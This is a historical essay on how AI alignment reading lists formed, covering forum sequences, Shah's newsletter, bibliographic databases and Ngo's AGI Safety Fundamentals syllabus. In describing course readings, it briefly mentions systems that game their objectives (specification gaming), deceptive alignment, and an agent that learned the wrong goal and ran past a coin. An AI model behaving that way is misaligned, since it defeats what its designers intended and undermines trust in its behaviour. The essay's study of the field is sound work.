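| Risks from Learned Optimization | Evan Hubinger and colleagues | 2019 | Several, with MIRI's support | Inner alignment |
| Cartesian Frames | Scott Garrabrant | 2020 | MIRI | Agent foundations |

Five of the twelve sequences come from MIRI's staff or, in Kosoy's case, a research associate. A generous count is seven, because Garrabrant co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* and Hubinger began the work on predictive models while at MIRI. On either count, MIRI remained by far the largest contributor, although the team widened the scope beyond that of the old forum. Only three of the five are about agent foundations. The other two are arguments about whether anybody's plan will work, and one gives considerable space to people who think MIRI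 is too pessimistic.

The 85 community sequences on the same page seem to come from a different period. The first twelve include work from 2025 and 2026. Two are about AI control, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned. Others cover continual learning in language model agents, an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and the research agenda of the Alignment Project. None of the curated sequences focuses on AI control or international agreements.

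### Lasting work, or a shelf nobody has updated

The list could be an endorsement. If so, the moderators looked for work that would last, and little since early 2023 has met their standard. Some of the old sequences have lasted. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "inner alignment" in the abstract of their 2023 paper with only a citation to the 2019 work, as authors do when they expect readers to know a text. Nine of the list's twelve sequences also came after the launch, so it is not just a leftover from that time.

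The infra-Bayesianism sequence is hard to fit into this reading. Its authors have added a note to the opening post saying that they don't recommend the sequence as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and it was not written with teaching in mind. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. In the June 2026 library, the original was still curated, while Gelb's was listed among the community sequences. The moderators might reasonably have kept the original for its results, some of which have appeared nowhere else. But if they were reviewing the curated sequences at all, it is odd that they hadn't added Gelb's.

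In 2021 the forum's FAQ recommended four introductory sequences to beginners: the three from the launch and Ngo's. One reader who found this list in late 2021 followed it literally, starting with the illustrated version of *Embedded Agency* because it came first. The reader found it a confusing introduction, though they later came to appreciate it, and for a while didn't know there was anything important to read outside the four sequences. Another commenter pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability and that Christiano's work had moved well beyond iterated amplification.

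Commenters who appear to be site staff agreed. One admitted they had been meaning to update the list for a while. Another offered to lightly edit and post a replacement paragraph from anyone who wrote one, so for a time an outsider could probably have rewritten the forum's official advice on what to read first. Nobody seems to have done so. A November 2026 copy of the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* lists the same four sequences and still describes Shah as "of DeepMind" and Ngo as "formerly of DeepMind", as the 2021 version did.

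Those admissions concern the FAQ, so they are only indirect evidence about the library's curated sequences. The team's other habits support the same conclusion. LessWrong's moderators also curate individual posts, about three a week on average, and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. At that rate they would have picked around 500 posts between the newest curated sequence and June 2026. Most of those posts may not have been about alignment, but the moderators were still looking for good writing. People were also still writing sequences, as the community section shows.

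Most likely, the moderators chose these sequences on their merits and stopped adding to the shelf in 2023 or soon after. AI control would then be missing because of the date, not because of anyone's opinion of the research. The date would also partly explain MIRI's large share, since the additions stopped just after its two big collections came out. Merton expected early authors to keep their places because readers trust famous names. Here they may have kept them because the shelf has no fixed length, so the moderators never have to remove one sequence to add another.

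### The yearly vote on old posts

Since late 2019, LessWrong has held a yearly review of posts that are at least a year old. Members nominate posts, write reviews of them, and then vote. The delay is meant to separate posts that people still use from those that were exciting only when they came out.

The vote is quadratic, so the points needed for a vote rise faster than its strength. In the rounds of the early 2020s, each voter had 500 points. A vote of strength 1 took 1 point, strength 4 took 10, and strength 9, the strongest, took 45. Voters could also vote against a post. A voter could support 11 posts at strength 9, for a combined strength of 99, or 50 posts at strength 4, for a combined 200. Voters therefore had a reason to save their strongest votes for the posts they cared about most, but a small group of enthusiasts could still lift a specialised post that most members had never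 read.

Much of the technical work in alignment is too difficult for the average member to judge. For example, the infra-Bayesianism introduction is linked from the results of LessWrong's review of 2020, published on 2 February 2022. The introduction describes its own "math textbook issue", meaning that readers have to learn many new concepts that build on one another and can't take it in at one sitting. Few voters can have checked the theorems, so their votes would have depended largely on what they had heard about the work, much like the readers Merton described, who choose by an author's name.

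Written reviews can explain what a score leaves out. In a comment below the same introduction, one of its authors still endorsed the research but thought many of the later posts could now be explained better from scratch, and was writing a "living textbook" to do so. Someone preparing a curriculum asked in reply whether a version was ready. If not, they would assign the existing post, though they expected many people would appreciate something more polished.

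## Newsletter summaries and literature databases since 2018

People write and curate sequences for later readers, but researchers already working on alignment also wanted to keep up with each week's papers and posts. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Value Learning* sequence, started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 to help them. The compilers of later, larger databases wanted to list everything, so they needed a rule for what counted as alignment research.

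### How the newsletter worked

At a CHAI seminar, somebody suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah already collected papers for his own use and offered to do the whole job. He wrote the newsletter for his colleagues for just under two months and sent out the first public issue on 9 April 2018, according to his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019).

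Shah looked for material in blogs, other newsletters, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site that recommends new preprints. Recommendation software therefore did some of the selecting before he judged anything. By 2019 Twitter was showing him more controversy and less research, and Arxiv Sanity had almost stopped turning up useful papers, for reasons he couldn't work out. He asked readers where else to look.

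Shah gave the items he covered in full a summary and usually an opinion. He wrote summaries the authors would agree with and used the opinions for his own views. He believed the opinions were probably the key feature, because authors tend to think their own ideas important and many papers aim to impress. He also highlighted items he thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read, which is close to choosing what they should all know. He did not mean this as a test of quality. A paper of practical tips on learning from human feedback might matter a great deal and still not be highlighted, because many researchers didn't work on such systems.

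Everything went into a public spreadsheet, and a script produced each week's email from it. Shah wanted readers to see him as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and the email as a list of the latest changes. Someone who came across a new paper could search the spreadsheet for a summary before deciding whether to read the paper. Shah searched it himself a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of something. He admitted that it held nothing from before 2018 and that he often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand.

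Outside readers of Shah's newsletter could not always tell whether he thought a paper was weak or just had little to say about it. He usually dropped from a summary any claim he thought was wrong, unless the article depended on it. He also kept two versions of the newsletter, and strong criticism appeared only in the one for CHAI. He held back partly because he expected that if he talked to the people who wrote a paper he disliked, he would think better of it about nine times in ten. He also didn't want to alienate people or have the whole field copy his mistakes.

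Each issue took 15 to 20 hours, nearly all of it Shah's time. He spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in the first year and estimated that he would have spent about half of them reading papers anyway. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks joined as writers that autumn, and in August 2019 Shah advertised for more. A month later CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced eight active summarisers, a formal application process and pay for anyone who wanted it. But by 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries and Shah was again producing most of the content, though he thought the recruits had done what he'd hoped for while they were active.

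### Who read it

The newsletter had 889 subscribers after one year and 2,443 after three. The share who opened a typical issue fell from just over 50 per cent to about 39 per cent, and the share who clicked on a link fell from 10–15 per cent to about 4 per cent. Opens still rose from about 450 to 950 per issue, while the number of people clicking stayed at around 100. Subscriptions then grew slowly to over 2,600 in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

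These numbers puzzled Shah, who estimated in 2019 that even if most technical and policy researchers in AI safety had subscribed, they would account for only 100 to 200 people. Of 25 subscribers he looked up at random, only six were AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk or members of the community around it. Another six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk, three were students, and he couldn't find five of them. One explanation he considered was that people subscribed to feel part of an elite that understood the jargon. A second-year college student replied that this "might be me at this point", but also described learning the subject by looking up whatever was unclear in a summary.

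The student was using the newsletter as an introduction, though Shah wrote it for people who already knew the basic arguments. He had listed helping beginners without mentors as its second benefit, but wasn't sure how large that benefit was. A summary of last week's paper is an odd place to begin, since it explains a small addition to a debate the reader doesn't yet know.

Shah's main worry was what economists call an information cascade. If nearly everyone in a field reads the same newsletter, they may all adopt a belief because it appeared there, then grow more confident when they see that others hold it too. He thought the risk was low because people would forget most individual ideas, so only one he repeated often could spread this way. The most likely candidate was his general opposition to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI safety, but that way of thinking was still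 common among researchers.

One commenter agreed with him, because the newsletter clearly marked which opinions were Shah's own, and suggested having two contributors write rival opinions of the same paper. Shah answered that journalism also separates reporter from source, yet people still agree with it uncritically. His evidence about Bostrom and Yudkowsky is reassuring only about established researchers, who had formed their views before the newsletter existed. Students with nothing to compare it with would have been easier to sway, but it is unclear from the subscriber counts and comments whether any were.

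### From an overview to one researcher's view

In April 2021 Shah reported that he had moved from writing summaries as advertisements towards writing them as explanations. An advertisement states a problem and a result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper, while an explanation sets out the main insight so that they don't need to. He sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject, such as Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Twice as many people were opening the newsletter, but no more of them clicked through to the originals, which is consistent with this change. The evidence is weak, however, because Shah was also covering fewer items per issue, so readers had fewer links to click.

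Newsletter readers increasingly knew papers through Shah's accounts of them, and they seem to have been happy with that. In a survey that spring, the ordinary summaries scored 4.27 out of 5, above the highlights (4.02) and the opinions (3.95). The single-subject issues came last at 3.88, which surprised Shah, since people had told him unprompted how much they liked them. Only 66 people answered, and researchers were more common among those who gave their names than among subscribers overall.

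The second change was in how Shah selected articles. Two years earlier he had feared that there would soon be too much to summarise, and by 2021 the literature had grown and he was covering less of it. At the time of the first retrospective he had been in the field for only about a year and a half, and his views had changed every couple of months. They had since settled, and he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know. He wrote that he now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, that other researchers would probably choose quite different ones, and that the newsletter had become a worse source for anyone who wanted an overview.

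He therefore asked readers not to treat inclusion as an evaluation of people's work. He argued that doing so would mislead even someone who trusted his judgement completely, because he often misjudged a paper's importance by his own standards. He was also choosing what other researchers would find useful to learn, and steady progress on a known problem might do a lot of good without containing anything they needed to hear about.

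A description of his editorial policy from a few weeks later makes the narrowing sound milder. Shah still tried to cover almost every new, high-quality piece directly about alignment. For the much larger body of work that was merely relevant to it, he relied on quick judgements and left out many good papers. Both accounts are probably right, with the cuts falling mainly on academic machine learning. Readers would have had the most trouble noticing cuts there, because nobody expected one newsletter to cover the whole field.

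The newsletter's definition of alignment was still loose in the last issue, which includes a DeepMind paper on the social harms of language models, such as discrimination, leaks of private information and misinformation. Shah listed it under technical alignment, though he wrote in his summary that it "doesn't cover alignment risks" and pointed readers to a different paper for those. So an item could appear under alignment because alignment researchers might want to know about it, even when Shah didn't think it was about alignment.

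By then the newsletter was no longer regular. Shah had published 145 issues in the first three years, almost one a week, but over the next nine months an issue came out every 11 days on average. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio edition read by Robert Miles, dates issue 171 to 23 January 2022 and issue 172 to 5 July. In issue 172, on LessWrong, Shah apologised for the "long hiatus" and explained that he had been very busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He meant to start again but wouldn't promise a weekly schedule. That issue consisted of job advertisements and other notices. Issue 173, on 21 July, had summaries again and is the last in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the list of issues on LessWrong.

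Shah was the newsletter's main writer, so it depended on his time and, eventually, his willingness to continue. Unlike the organisers of a 14-hour course, he did not have to leave material out to fit a fixed length.

### A database with a test of motive

In December 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which was meant to depend less on one person's taste. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare organisations by their research and to provide a base for later reviews of the field. They tried to be complete only for conventional publications from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with an explicit interest in the safety of such systems, which came to about 360 items. They added about 570 more, including older work, blog posts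 and papers from elsewhere.

Riedel and Deibel included an item only if it had real content on safety, was intended for researchers, and met a standard of seriousness low enough for any paper on a preprint server to pass. The work also had to be directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well, so they excluded anything that would probably have existed without that concern. They conceded that this last test was subjective. But a rule based on relevance would have let in far too many papers, and one based on wording would have penalized authors who avoided mentioning transformative AI for the sake of appearances.

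Under this rule, work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about a being that predicts one's choice, counted as technical safety research, but papers on the safety of self-driving cars generally did not. The rule also excluded philosophy about the moral worth of animals, although Riedel and Deibel thought it relevant because an AI with bad goals regarding animals would be dangerous. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* qualified, despite its wide readership, because it has substantial research content.

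When a reader complained that the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* left out Dan Hendrycks's papers, one of the compilers replied in the comments that they were "very borderline" and, on reflection, probably shouldn't go in. The compiler thought that Hendrycks's research would have happened even if nobody had worried about transformative AI, though they did not doubt its quality. They added the papers for the time being and guessed that the next year's review would remove them. Yet Hendrycks had joined the Alignment Newsletter to summarise work on robustness and uncertainty. Shah could include such papers in the newsletter because researchers might learn from them, regardless of why they were written.

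The choice of rule could even reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel found fewer technical safety papers in 2020 than in 2019 and couldn't explain the drop. Its size depended on what they counted:

| Technical safety research included | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Conventional papers from anywhere | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Blog posts and other web content as well | 125 | 161 | +29% |

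By subtraction, papers from outside the 17 organisations rose from 19 to 32. Some of the drop may only reflect late reporting, because the compilers got many titles from the organisations' own lists and from earlier reviews, which would not yet have had all of 2020's papers. But late reporting should also have affected work on governance and forecasting, where they saw no decline. Research may have been moving onto forums, but the compilers covered blog posts haphazardly, and a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper. They sensibly refused to draw a conclusion.

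Format also affected which organisations looked important. Riedel and Deibel named CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as the largest contributors of technical research. MIRI was not among the four, although it supplied more of the Alignment Forum's curated sequences than anyone else. They warned that their figures were a poor guide to MIRI's impact because of its unusual way of working. They divided credit for joint papers equally between the organisations involved because they couldn't find out who had done what. They also charted which organisations published together, a method that later studies of co-authorship and citation developed much further.

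Ozzie Gooen then built a website for browsing the collection. Gooen's *AI Safety Papers* describes it as a way to explore the papers quickly, with the newsletter's summaries shown beside them. One person who tried it praised the design but couldn't find a blog post they were looking for, and couldn't think what they would use the site for, except perhaps to get an article of their own included. They suggested recommending some papers on the opening page, which could help beginners who don't know which of the several hundred papers to look up.

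### Reviews by organisation and by agenda

The *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* was also written for donors. A writer known as Larks published it under that or a similar title every December from 2016 to 2021. Larks went through the year's output organisation by organisation, commented on individual papers and ended with a decision about where to give. In 2019 Shah recommended the review to a reader who wanted an annual digest, as a way to pick out the most interesting papers before looking up their summaries in the spreadsheet. It would also give the reader a perspective other than Shah's, including work on agent foundations that he hadn't covered.

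A review of this kind can assess only what an organisation makes public, so it leaves out unpublished results even if they are central to alignment by any definition. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private. Larks, who had donated to MIRI for years, declined to donate that December because there was too little to judge.

The *Shallow review* series, which Gavin Leech and a co-author who posts as Stag began in November 2023, is arranged by research agenda instead. A typical entry lists the agenda's goals, the people working on it, their recent publications and criticisms of the agenda. The first edition covered "live agendas", and the second and third, from December 2024 and December 2025, covered "technical AI safety". The authors called the reviews shallow because they weren't specialists in most of the subjects and had spent only an hour or two on each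 entry.

A text is included here only if it belongs to a programme that somebody is still pursuing. *Embedded Agency* would qualify as background to current work on agent foundations, but if everyone gave up on its problems, it would have no entry to appear under, however many people had learned from it. The Alignment Forum's curated collection has the opposite bias, towards old work. The restriction to "technical" work also excludes governance, which Riedel and Deibel had included. The arrangement has one clear advantage over a database for newcomers, because it shows that the papers belong to competing programmes and who disagrees with them.

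### Language models as compilers

Shah found that reading took too long, and by 2026 several people were using language models to do it. The website *The Guardrail* uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to screen new preprints every day. The model discards those it classifies as irrelevant to AI safety, sorts the rest into ten areas and summarises each paper in a sentence or two. The site also publishes a weekly top ten. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built by someone who had been learning the subject for about a month and couldn't find the papers they needed. Its summaries are mainly for another AI, which reads them all and selects papers to examine more closely for a particular problem.

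Another project used a model to screen the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, which was more than Shah could have read even with eight paid summarisers. The model classed 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026.

The speed does not settle which papers belong, because a model that sees only the abstract has to rely on what the authors chose to mention there. A paper by someone who worries about transformative AI but leaves it out of the abstract for the sake of appearances would pass Riedel and Deibel's test and might fail this one. A robustness paper like Hendrycks's could easily fail their test and pass this one. Some of the growth since 2019 may therefore come from authors who now call their work safety research when they would once have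 called it robustness or reliability, and a classifier that reads only abstracts cannot separate that from an increase in the work itself.

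## The first shared course, 2020 to 2022

A database is little help to someone who doesn't yet know what to look up. In Cambridge, around 2020, newcomers could instead join a casual reading group on AI safety papers and blog posts, but many stopped coming because they couldn't follow the discussion.

### A reading group that newcomers kept leaving

The group's organiser, who later co-founded BlueDot Impact, thought it served nobody well. Beginners couldn't tell whether they needed to know machine learning to take part. Experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. Even regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, because what they knew depended on which weeks they had attended.

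The usual advice, to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers, was no better. Beginners couldn't tell which posts mattered. Researchers had little time to explain the basics to each person who asked, and shy people didn't ask. MIRI, CHAI and 80,000 Hours had published study guides by then, but these were easy to miss. In a later online discussion of alignment courses, one person hadn't known that CHAI or 80,000 Hours recommended any material, while another had used CHAI's list and found it very useful.

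In November 2020 Richard Ngo, who had left DeepMind for a PhD at Cambridge, offered to put together a syllabus while discussing the reading group with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism organisation. In a late-2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ngo confirmed that he had found the thinking in AI safety more muddled than he expected when he entered the field, and that this was one reason for both the course and his earlier report, *AGI safety from first principles*. The initial plan was for newcomers to take the course and then join the reading group.

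Ngo asked himself what would have helped him most when he was starting out. He didn't have time to write much new material, so he selected existing texts. The weekly discussions followed the format of introductory programmes at university effective altruism groups. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to write its own course and failed. A November 2021 comparison of the two projects in RAISE's post-mortem concludes that using existing texts mattered more than money and senior staff. Its author was "honestly perplexed" that nobody around RAISE had thought of doing this. Ngo had talked to them about RAISE at the time and hadn't thought of it either.

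The first round ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups took part, in two groups of five led by Ngo and Evan Hubinger. The organisers hoped that the participants would teach later rounds.

Erwan had planned a larger course in Cambridge, but because of the pandemic he opened the second round to anyone online. He expected about 50 applications. He later put the number received at 268 in one place and 258 in another, and his co-founder remembered 230. Many people were under lockdown that summer, and the effective altruism movement had spent years calling AI safety a pressing problem without giving those it persuaded much to do about it. Erwan admitted 168 people and recruited 28 facilitators. Ngo's figures that autumn were about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, perhaps because some had dropped out. About 120 people attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

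For the third round, in early 2022, the organisers offered facilitators £800 each. Applicants had to know at least half of the readings or ideas in a syllabus already, according to *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*. The 15 facilitators from the previous summer who answered a survey had read, on average, 68 per cent of the core readings and 38 per cent of the further readings before the programme. Ngo's core therefore consisted largely of texts that people in the field already knew, which suggests that a canon of sorts existed before the course. However, some of these facilitators had probably taken the first round and met the texts through Ngo, so the evidence is imperfect.

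### The syllabus of October 2021

Ngo posted a revised syllabus on 20 October 2021. Participants would meet for an hour and a half each week in groups of four to six, matched by how much they knew about machine learning and safety. They would prepare for about two hours beforehand and finish with a project of their own. An optional week 0 covered the basics of machine learning. The other seven weeks had four core readings each:

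- Week 1 was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. Participants read four background claims by Nate Soares of MIRI, the opening of Ngo's own report, and Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods relying on computing power win in the long run. They also read Holden Karnofsky's summary of a forecast based on the computing power needed to train networks as large as a human brain.
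- Week 2 was about goals. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues gave examples of systems that score well by doing the wrong thing. The other readings were the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and two sections of a report by Joe Carlsmith on AI that seeks power.
- Week 3 was about how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. The readings were Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", part of a paper on the intelligence explosion by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, the part of *Risks from Learned Optimization* about deception, and a talk by Christiano that maps out the field.
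- Week 4 covered ways to learn from people, such as copying their actions, asking which of two outputs they prefer, and inferring their goals from their behaviour.
- Week 5 covered scalable oversight. In one reading, an OpenAI model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised its own summaries until it had covered the whole book. Another proposed a debate between two AI systems with a person as judge. The other two were about iterated amplification.
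- Week 6, "Other paradigms for safety work", had two readings on interpretability and two on MIRI's research.
- Week 7 was about AI governance. The readings included Allan Dafoe's overview and Bostrom's argument that some future invention could be catastrophic by default.

The times Ngo listed for these readings add up to just over 12 hours, close to the 14-hour limit for a seven-week course. That total leaves out the reading on inferring goals, because the time it took depended on what participants already knew.

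Ngo took the structure of the middle weeks from Christiano. Christiano's talk in week 3 divides alignment methods into those that "learn from teacher" and those that "build a better teacher", and these became the topics of weeks 4 and 5. Ngo then put interpretability and agent foundations in a single week as "other" paradigms, although they have little in common except that neither fits Christiano's two categories. Guillory warned that a syllabus can make its texts look like parts of a single argument. Ngo's syllabus did present several paradigms, but it described them from the standpoint of Christiano's.

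### Who was on the list

The counts below cover weeks 1 to 7. Each item on the list counts as one reading, even if it is only part of a longer work, and is credited to its first-named author and that author's employer at the time. The counts leave out one item from each year's list, for which the reading varied by participant. MIRI's total includes three texts by Hubinger from 2019, when MIRI supported his research. Authors often post the same text in several places, so some readings could be classed as either forum posts or other web pages.

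Counted this way, the 2021 syllabus had 27 core readings. Christiano was first author of four and had worked on the research behind three more, so he contributed to about a quarter of the core. Hubinger was first author of three, and Bostrom, Soares and Muehlhauser of two each. Eight readings came from OpenAI and seven from MIRI. The core drew on three of the Alignment Forum's curated sequences: Ngo's report, *Embedded Agency* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Only eight of the 27 readings were forum posts, so somebody who had followed the advice to read the whole forum would have missed most of what Ngo considered essential. None of the core readings came from the AI ethics literature.

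Eliezer Yudkowsky was not among the authors either, though he may have been earlier. Another group adapted a previous version of Ngo's syllabus as the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, and its required readings include a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on optimisation and the intelligence explosion. The group may have added that essay, but it credited the Cambridge syllabus for everything. In October 2021 the paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon covered that subject instead.

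In the notes to the 2022 version, Ngo called Yudkowsky's podcast conversation with Sam Harris "probably the best standalone resource for introducing AGI risk", but made it further reading. Length was one obstacle, since the conversation's 110 minutes would have used up nearly a whole week's preparation. Length can't be the full explanation, because Yudkowsky also wrote many short essays, and the two on the list were also further reading. Ngo had said in 2020 that the early arguments about AGI had little to do with modern machine learning, and he built the course around machine learning.

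Merton's account suggests that Yudkowsky, the field's best-known early author, should have been hard to remove. His ideas were still in the course, in texts by other people. Soares and Muehlhauser had both worked at MIRI, and Bostrom's chapter makes an argument that Yudkowsky also made. But some of his concerns were missing. One reader who skimmed the syllabus thought many disagreements about AI risk come down to how badly people expect humanity to handle a challenge, and found nothing about this in the course.

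### What had moved a year later

The 2022 syllabus, which the organisers kept online as an archived copy, has 34 core readings, counted by the same rules. Nineteen of the 27 core readings from 2021 remained in the core, some in a different form, and seven became further readings. Only Bostrom's governance paper, which had been the longest reading at 60 minutes, was dropped entirely. Fifteen core readings were new, ten of them from 2022.

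| Week | No longer core in 2022 | New in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Steinhardt on how larger systems differ |
| 2 | Hubinger's introduction to learned optimisation; Carlsmith on power-seeking | Langosco on goals that generalise badly; Ngo's 2022 paper on deep learning |
| 3 | Hubinger on deceptive alignment | Steinhardt on strange failures; another section of Ngo's 2020 report |
| 4 | Stiennon on learning to summarise | Ouyang, Saunders and Perez on language models; Christiano on inferring goals |
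| 5 | None | Barnes and Christiano on a flaw in debate |
| 6 | Hubinger on Chris Olah's views; Soares on MIRI's approach | Two texts by Olah; Meng on editing facts in a model; McGrath on chess |
| 7 | Muehlhauser on grants; Bostrom on dangerous inventions | Ngo on careers |

The core no longer included any of Hubinger's three texts. In week 2, a paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues now explained that a system trained on the right objective may still learn the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had made this point in theory, while Langosco's team trained agents that actually learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. This experiment is easier to understand than an argument about hypothetical planners, and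 it is better evidence.

The change may also have been a response to feedback. After the summer round of 2021, participants often said they were still confused about mesa-optimisers (Hubinger's term for learned models that do their own planning) and about inner and outer alignment. In 2022 Ngo introduced the two problems as "goal misgeneralization" and "reward misspecification", with the older terms in brackets. Kuhn thought textbooks hide such changes, but the course's further readings still include Hubinger's paper, with a note that it is the original presentation of the inner alignment problem.

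The readings also became shorter, with the average listed time falling from about 27 minutes in 2021 to about 19 in 2022. Some of the drop came from better estimates, since Ngo cut the listed time for "The Bitter Lesson" from 15 minutes to 5 without changing the text. But he also replaced 45 minutes of OpenAI's paper on summarising books with a five-minute blog post about it. In week 4, participants read four blog posts of about ten minutes each and then one of the papers behind them. The shorter texts let Ngo add seven readings while reducing the total listed time by about an hour and a half. The debate proposal was an exception, as the first part of the paper replaced a blog post.

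| First author's employer | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 12 |
| MIRI | 7 | 3 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 3 | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy | 3 | 1 |
| DeepMind | 1 | 3 |
| Other universities | 2 | 7 |
| Elsewhere or none | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 34 |

| Type of text | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 8 | 7 |
| Other blog post or web page | 10 | 16 |
| Paper or report | 6 | 8 |
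| Book chapter | 1 | 1 |
| Recorded talk or lecture | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI was the largest source in both years, probably because it had done much of the work on learning from human feedback and scalable oversight, and had written short, clear blog posts about its papers. A course with two hours a week needs such texts, so a group that publishes only long papers is at a disadvantage, however good they are. Ngo had joined OpenAI's governance team in 2021, and two of the 12 readings from 2022 are his own, which might suggest favouritism, but OpenAI's research and blog posts are a simpler explanation.

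MIRI's share fell from about a quarter to less than a tenth. Agent foundations went from 55 minutes of reading to 25 or 30, with the first part of *Embedded Agency* and a choice of one of three blog posts or talks. The topic now shared week 7 with governance and careers, and was later dropped from the course. Ngo wrote in the notes that there were many disagreements about how relevant this research is to deep learning systems. Interpretability, which was much closer to existing systems, got all of week 6, and its reading rose from 60 minutes to 95.

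Time for governance fell from about two hours to 50 minutes, a larger cut than agent foundations had. This doesn't suggest that Ngo had lost interest in governance, since he worked on it himself and had helped organisers of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative design a separate course, which was by then available to people who wanted more. *AI Governance Course* describes its eight weeks of readings. No comparable course took over the readings on agent foundations. The follow-up syllabus, *Alignment 201 curriculum*, was meant for participants who had already taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning.

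Ngo gained the most, going from one core reading to four. He had often struggled to find a text that said what he wanted, which makes the increase look less self-serving. BlueDot's co-founder later described the same problem, saying that when the team designed a syllabus, they often found that nobody had written a paper explaining the idea they needed. A course can therefore add to a canon as well as select from it, because its designer is the first to notice what is missing and has an audience ready for whatever fills the gap.

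### Will AI have goals at all?

"Will humans build goal-directed agents?", a post from Rohin Shah's *Value Learning* sequence, shows how a reading could enter and leave the core. Week 2 of the *Technical AI Safety Reading List* requires it. Shah had argued that an AI could be highly intelligent without pursuing goals of its own, and in this post he considers whether people will build goal-directed AI anyway.

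In his chapter, also in week 2, Bostrom argues that almost any final goal would give an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. This argument applies only to systems that have a final goal, so it wouldn't apply to an AI that could answer questions or write software without pursuing anything over the long run, however intelligent it was.

In the October 2021 version, Ngo made Shah's post optional. A former participant, who hadn't found the post very convincing, objected because every remaining core reading in week 2 now assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had assumed this too before the course. AI systems have an objective function (the score that training tries to raise), so it seemed to follow that a superintelligent one would reshape the world to raise its score. Popular introductions by Yudkowsky and the website Wait But Why seemed to make the same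 assumption. The participant realised that the conclusion didn't follow only after reading the section on goals and agency in Ngo's report, which was part of the programme.

Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question, but he wasn't satisfied with any existing text on it. At first he thought his own report came closest, but he then decided that Carlsmith had covered the question better and replaced the last reading of week 2 with two sections of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith sets out what it would mean for an AI to be goal-directed in a worrying way and gives reasons to expect such systems. The change put the question back in the core, this time with a text that mostly argues for one answer.

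By the end of 2022 Carlsmith's sections were optional as well. Ngo's own new paper on how misaligned goals might arise in deep learning had replaced them. He explained the view behind it to 80,000 Hours. He said that systems were becoming able to do tasks they weren't trained on, and that he found it very plausible they would do so by reasoning about which actions lead to which outcomes. He was much less sure whether existing systems did this. He said programs that play StarCraft or Dota might be planning, or they might have learned many rules of thumb.

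The 2022 syllabus still reflected that uncertainty, but mainly in the exercises and discussion prompts. One of week 2's three exercises was to think of a test for whether a neural network is planning internally, and one prompt was about when it is useful to say that a chess program has the goal of winning. Participants had to do only one exercise a week. In the summer of 2021, the exercises had been the worst-rated part of the course, at 5.7 out of 10, and many people had skipped them because nobody brought them up in the discussion.

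After one person objected in a comment, Ngo changed what everybody in the next round would read, without needing a committee's approval. This made the syllabus easy to correct, but a correction lasted only as long as Ngo remembered or agreed with the reason for it. He may well have thought that his new paper answered the objection. But a participant who doubted that AI would have goals would have found less in the 2022 core that started from that doubt than in the version with Shah's post.

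Later participants made a broader version of the same complaint. In *Thread*, Clifford asked people who had taken the course for their reflections. They valued the vocabulary and the overview, but one wanted more counter-arguments to the standard case for AI risk. Another had hoped for arguments on both sides, found few, and hadn't changed their mind much. In 2021, Erwan had already wondered whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against the importance of AI safety, because this one just introduced the arguments in favour.

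### The case for a common syllabus

BlueDot's co-founder later gave four reasons why the course had been worth running. It saved people time, since making one's own syllabus is slow even for very able people. It showed the best texts to people who might otherwise have missed them on the forums. It brought in more people, which any field eventually needs. And it laid out the existing ideas so that newcomers could criticise them or notice what they left out.

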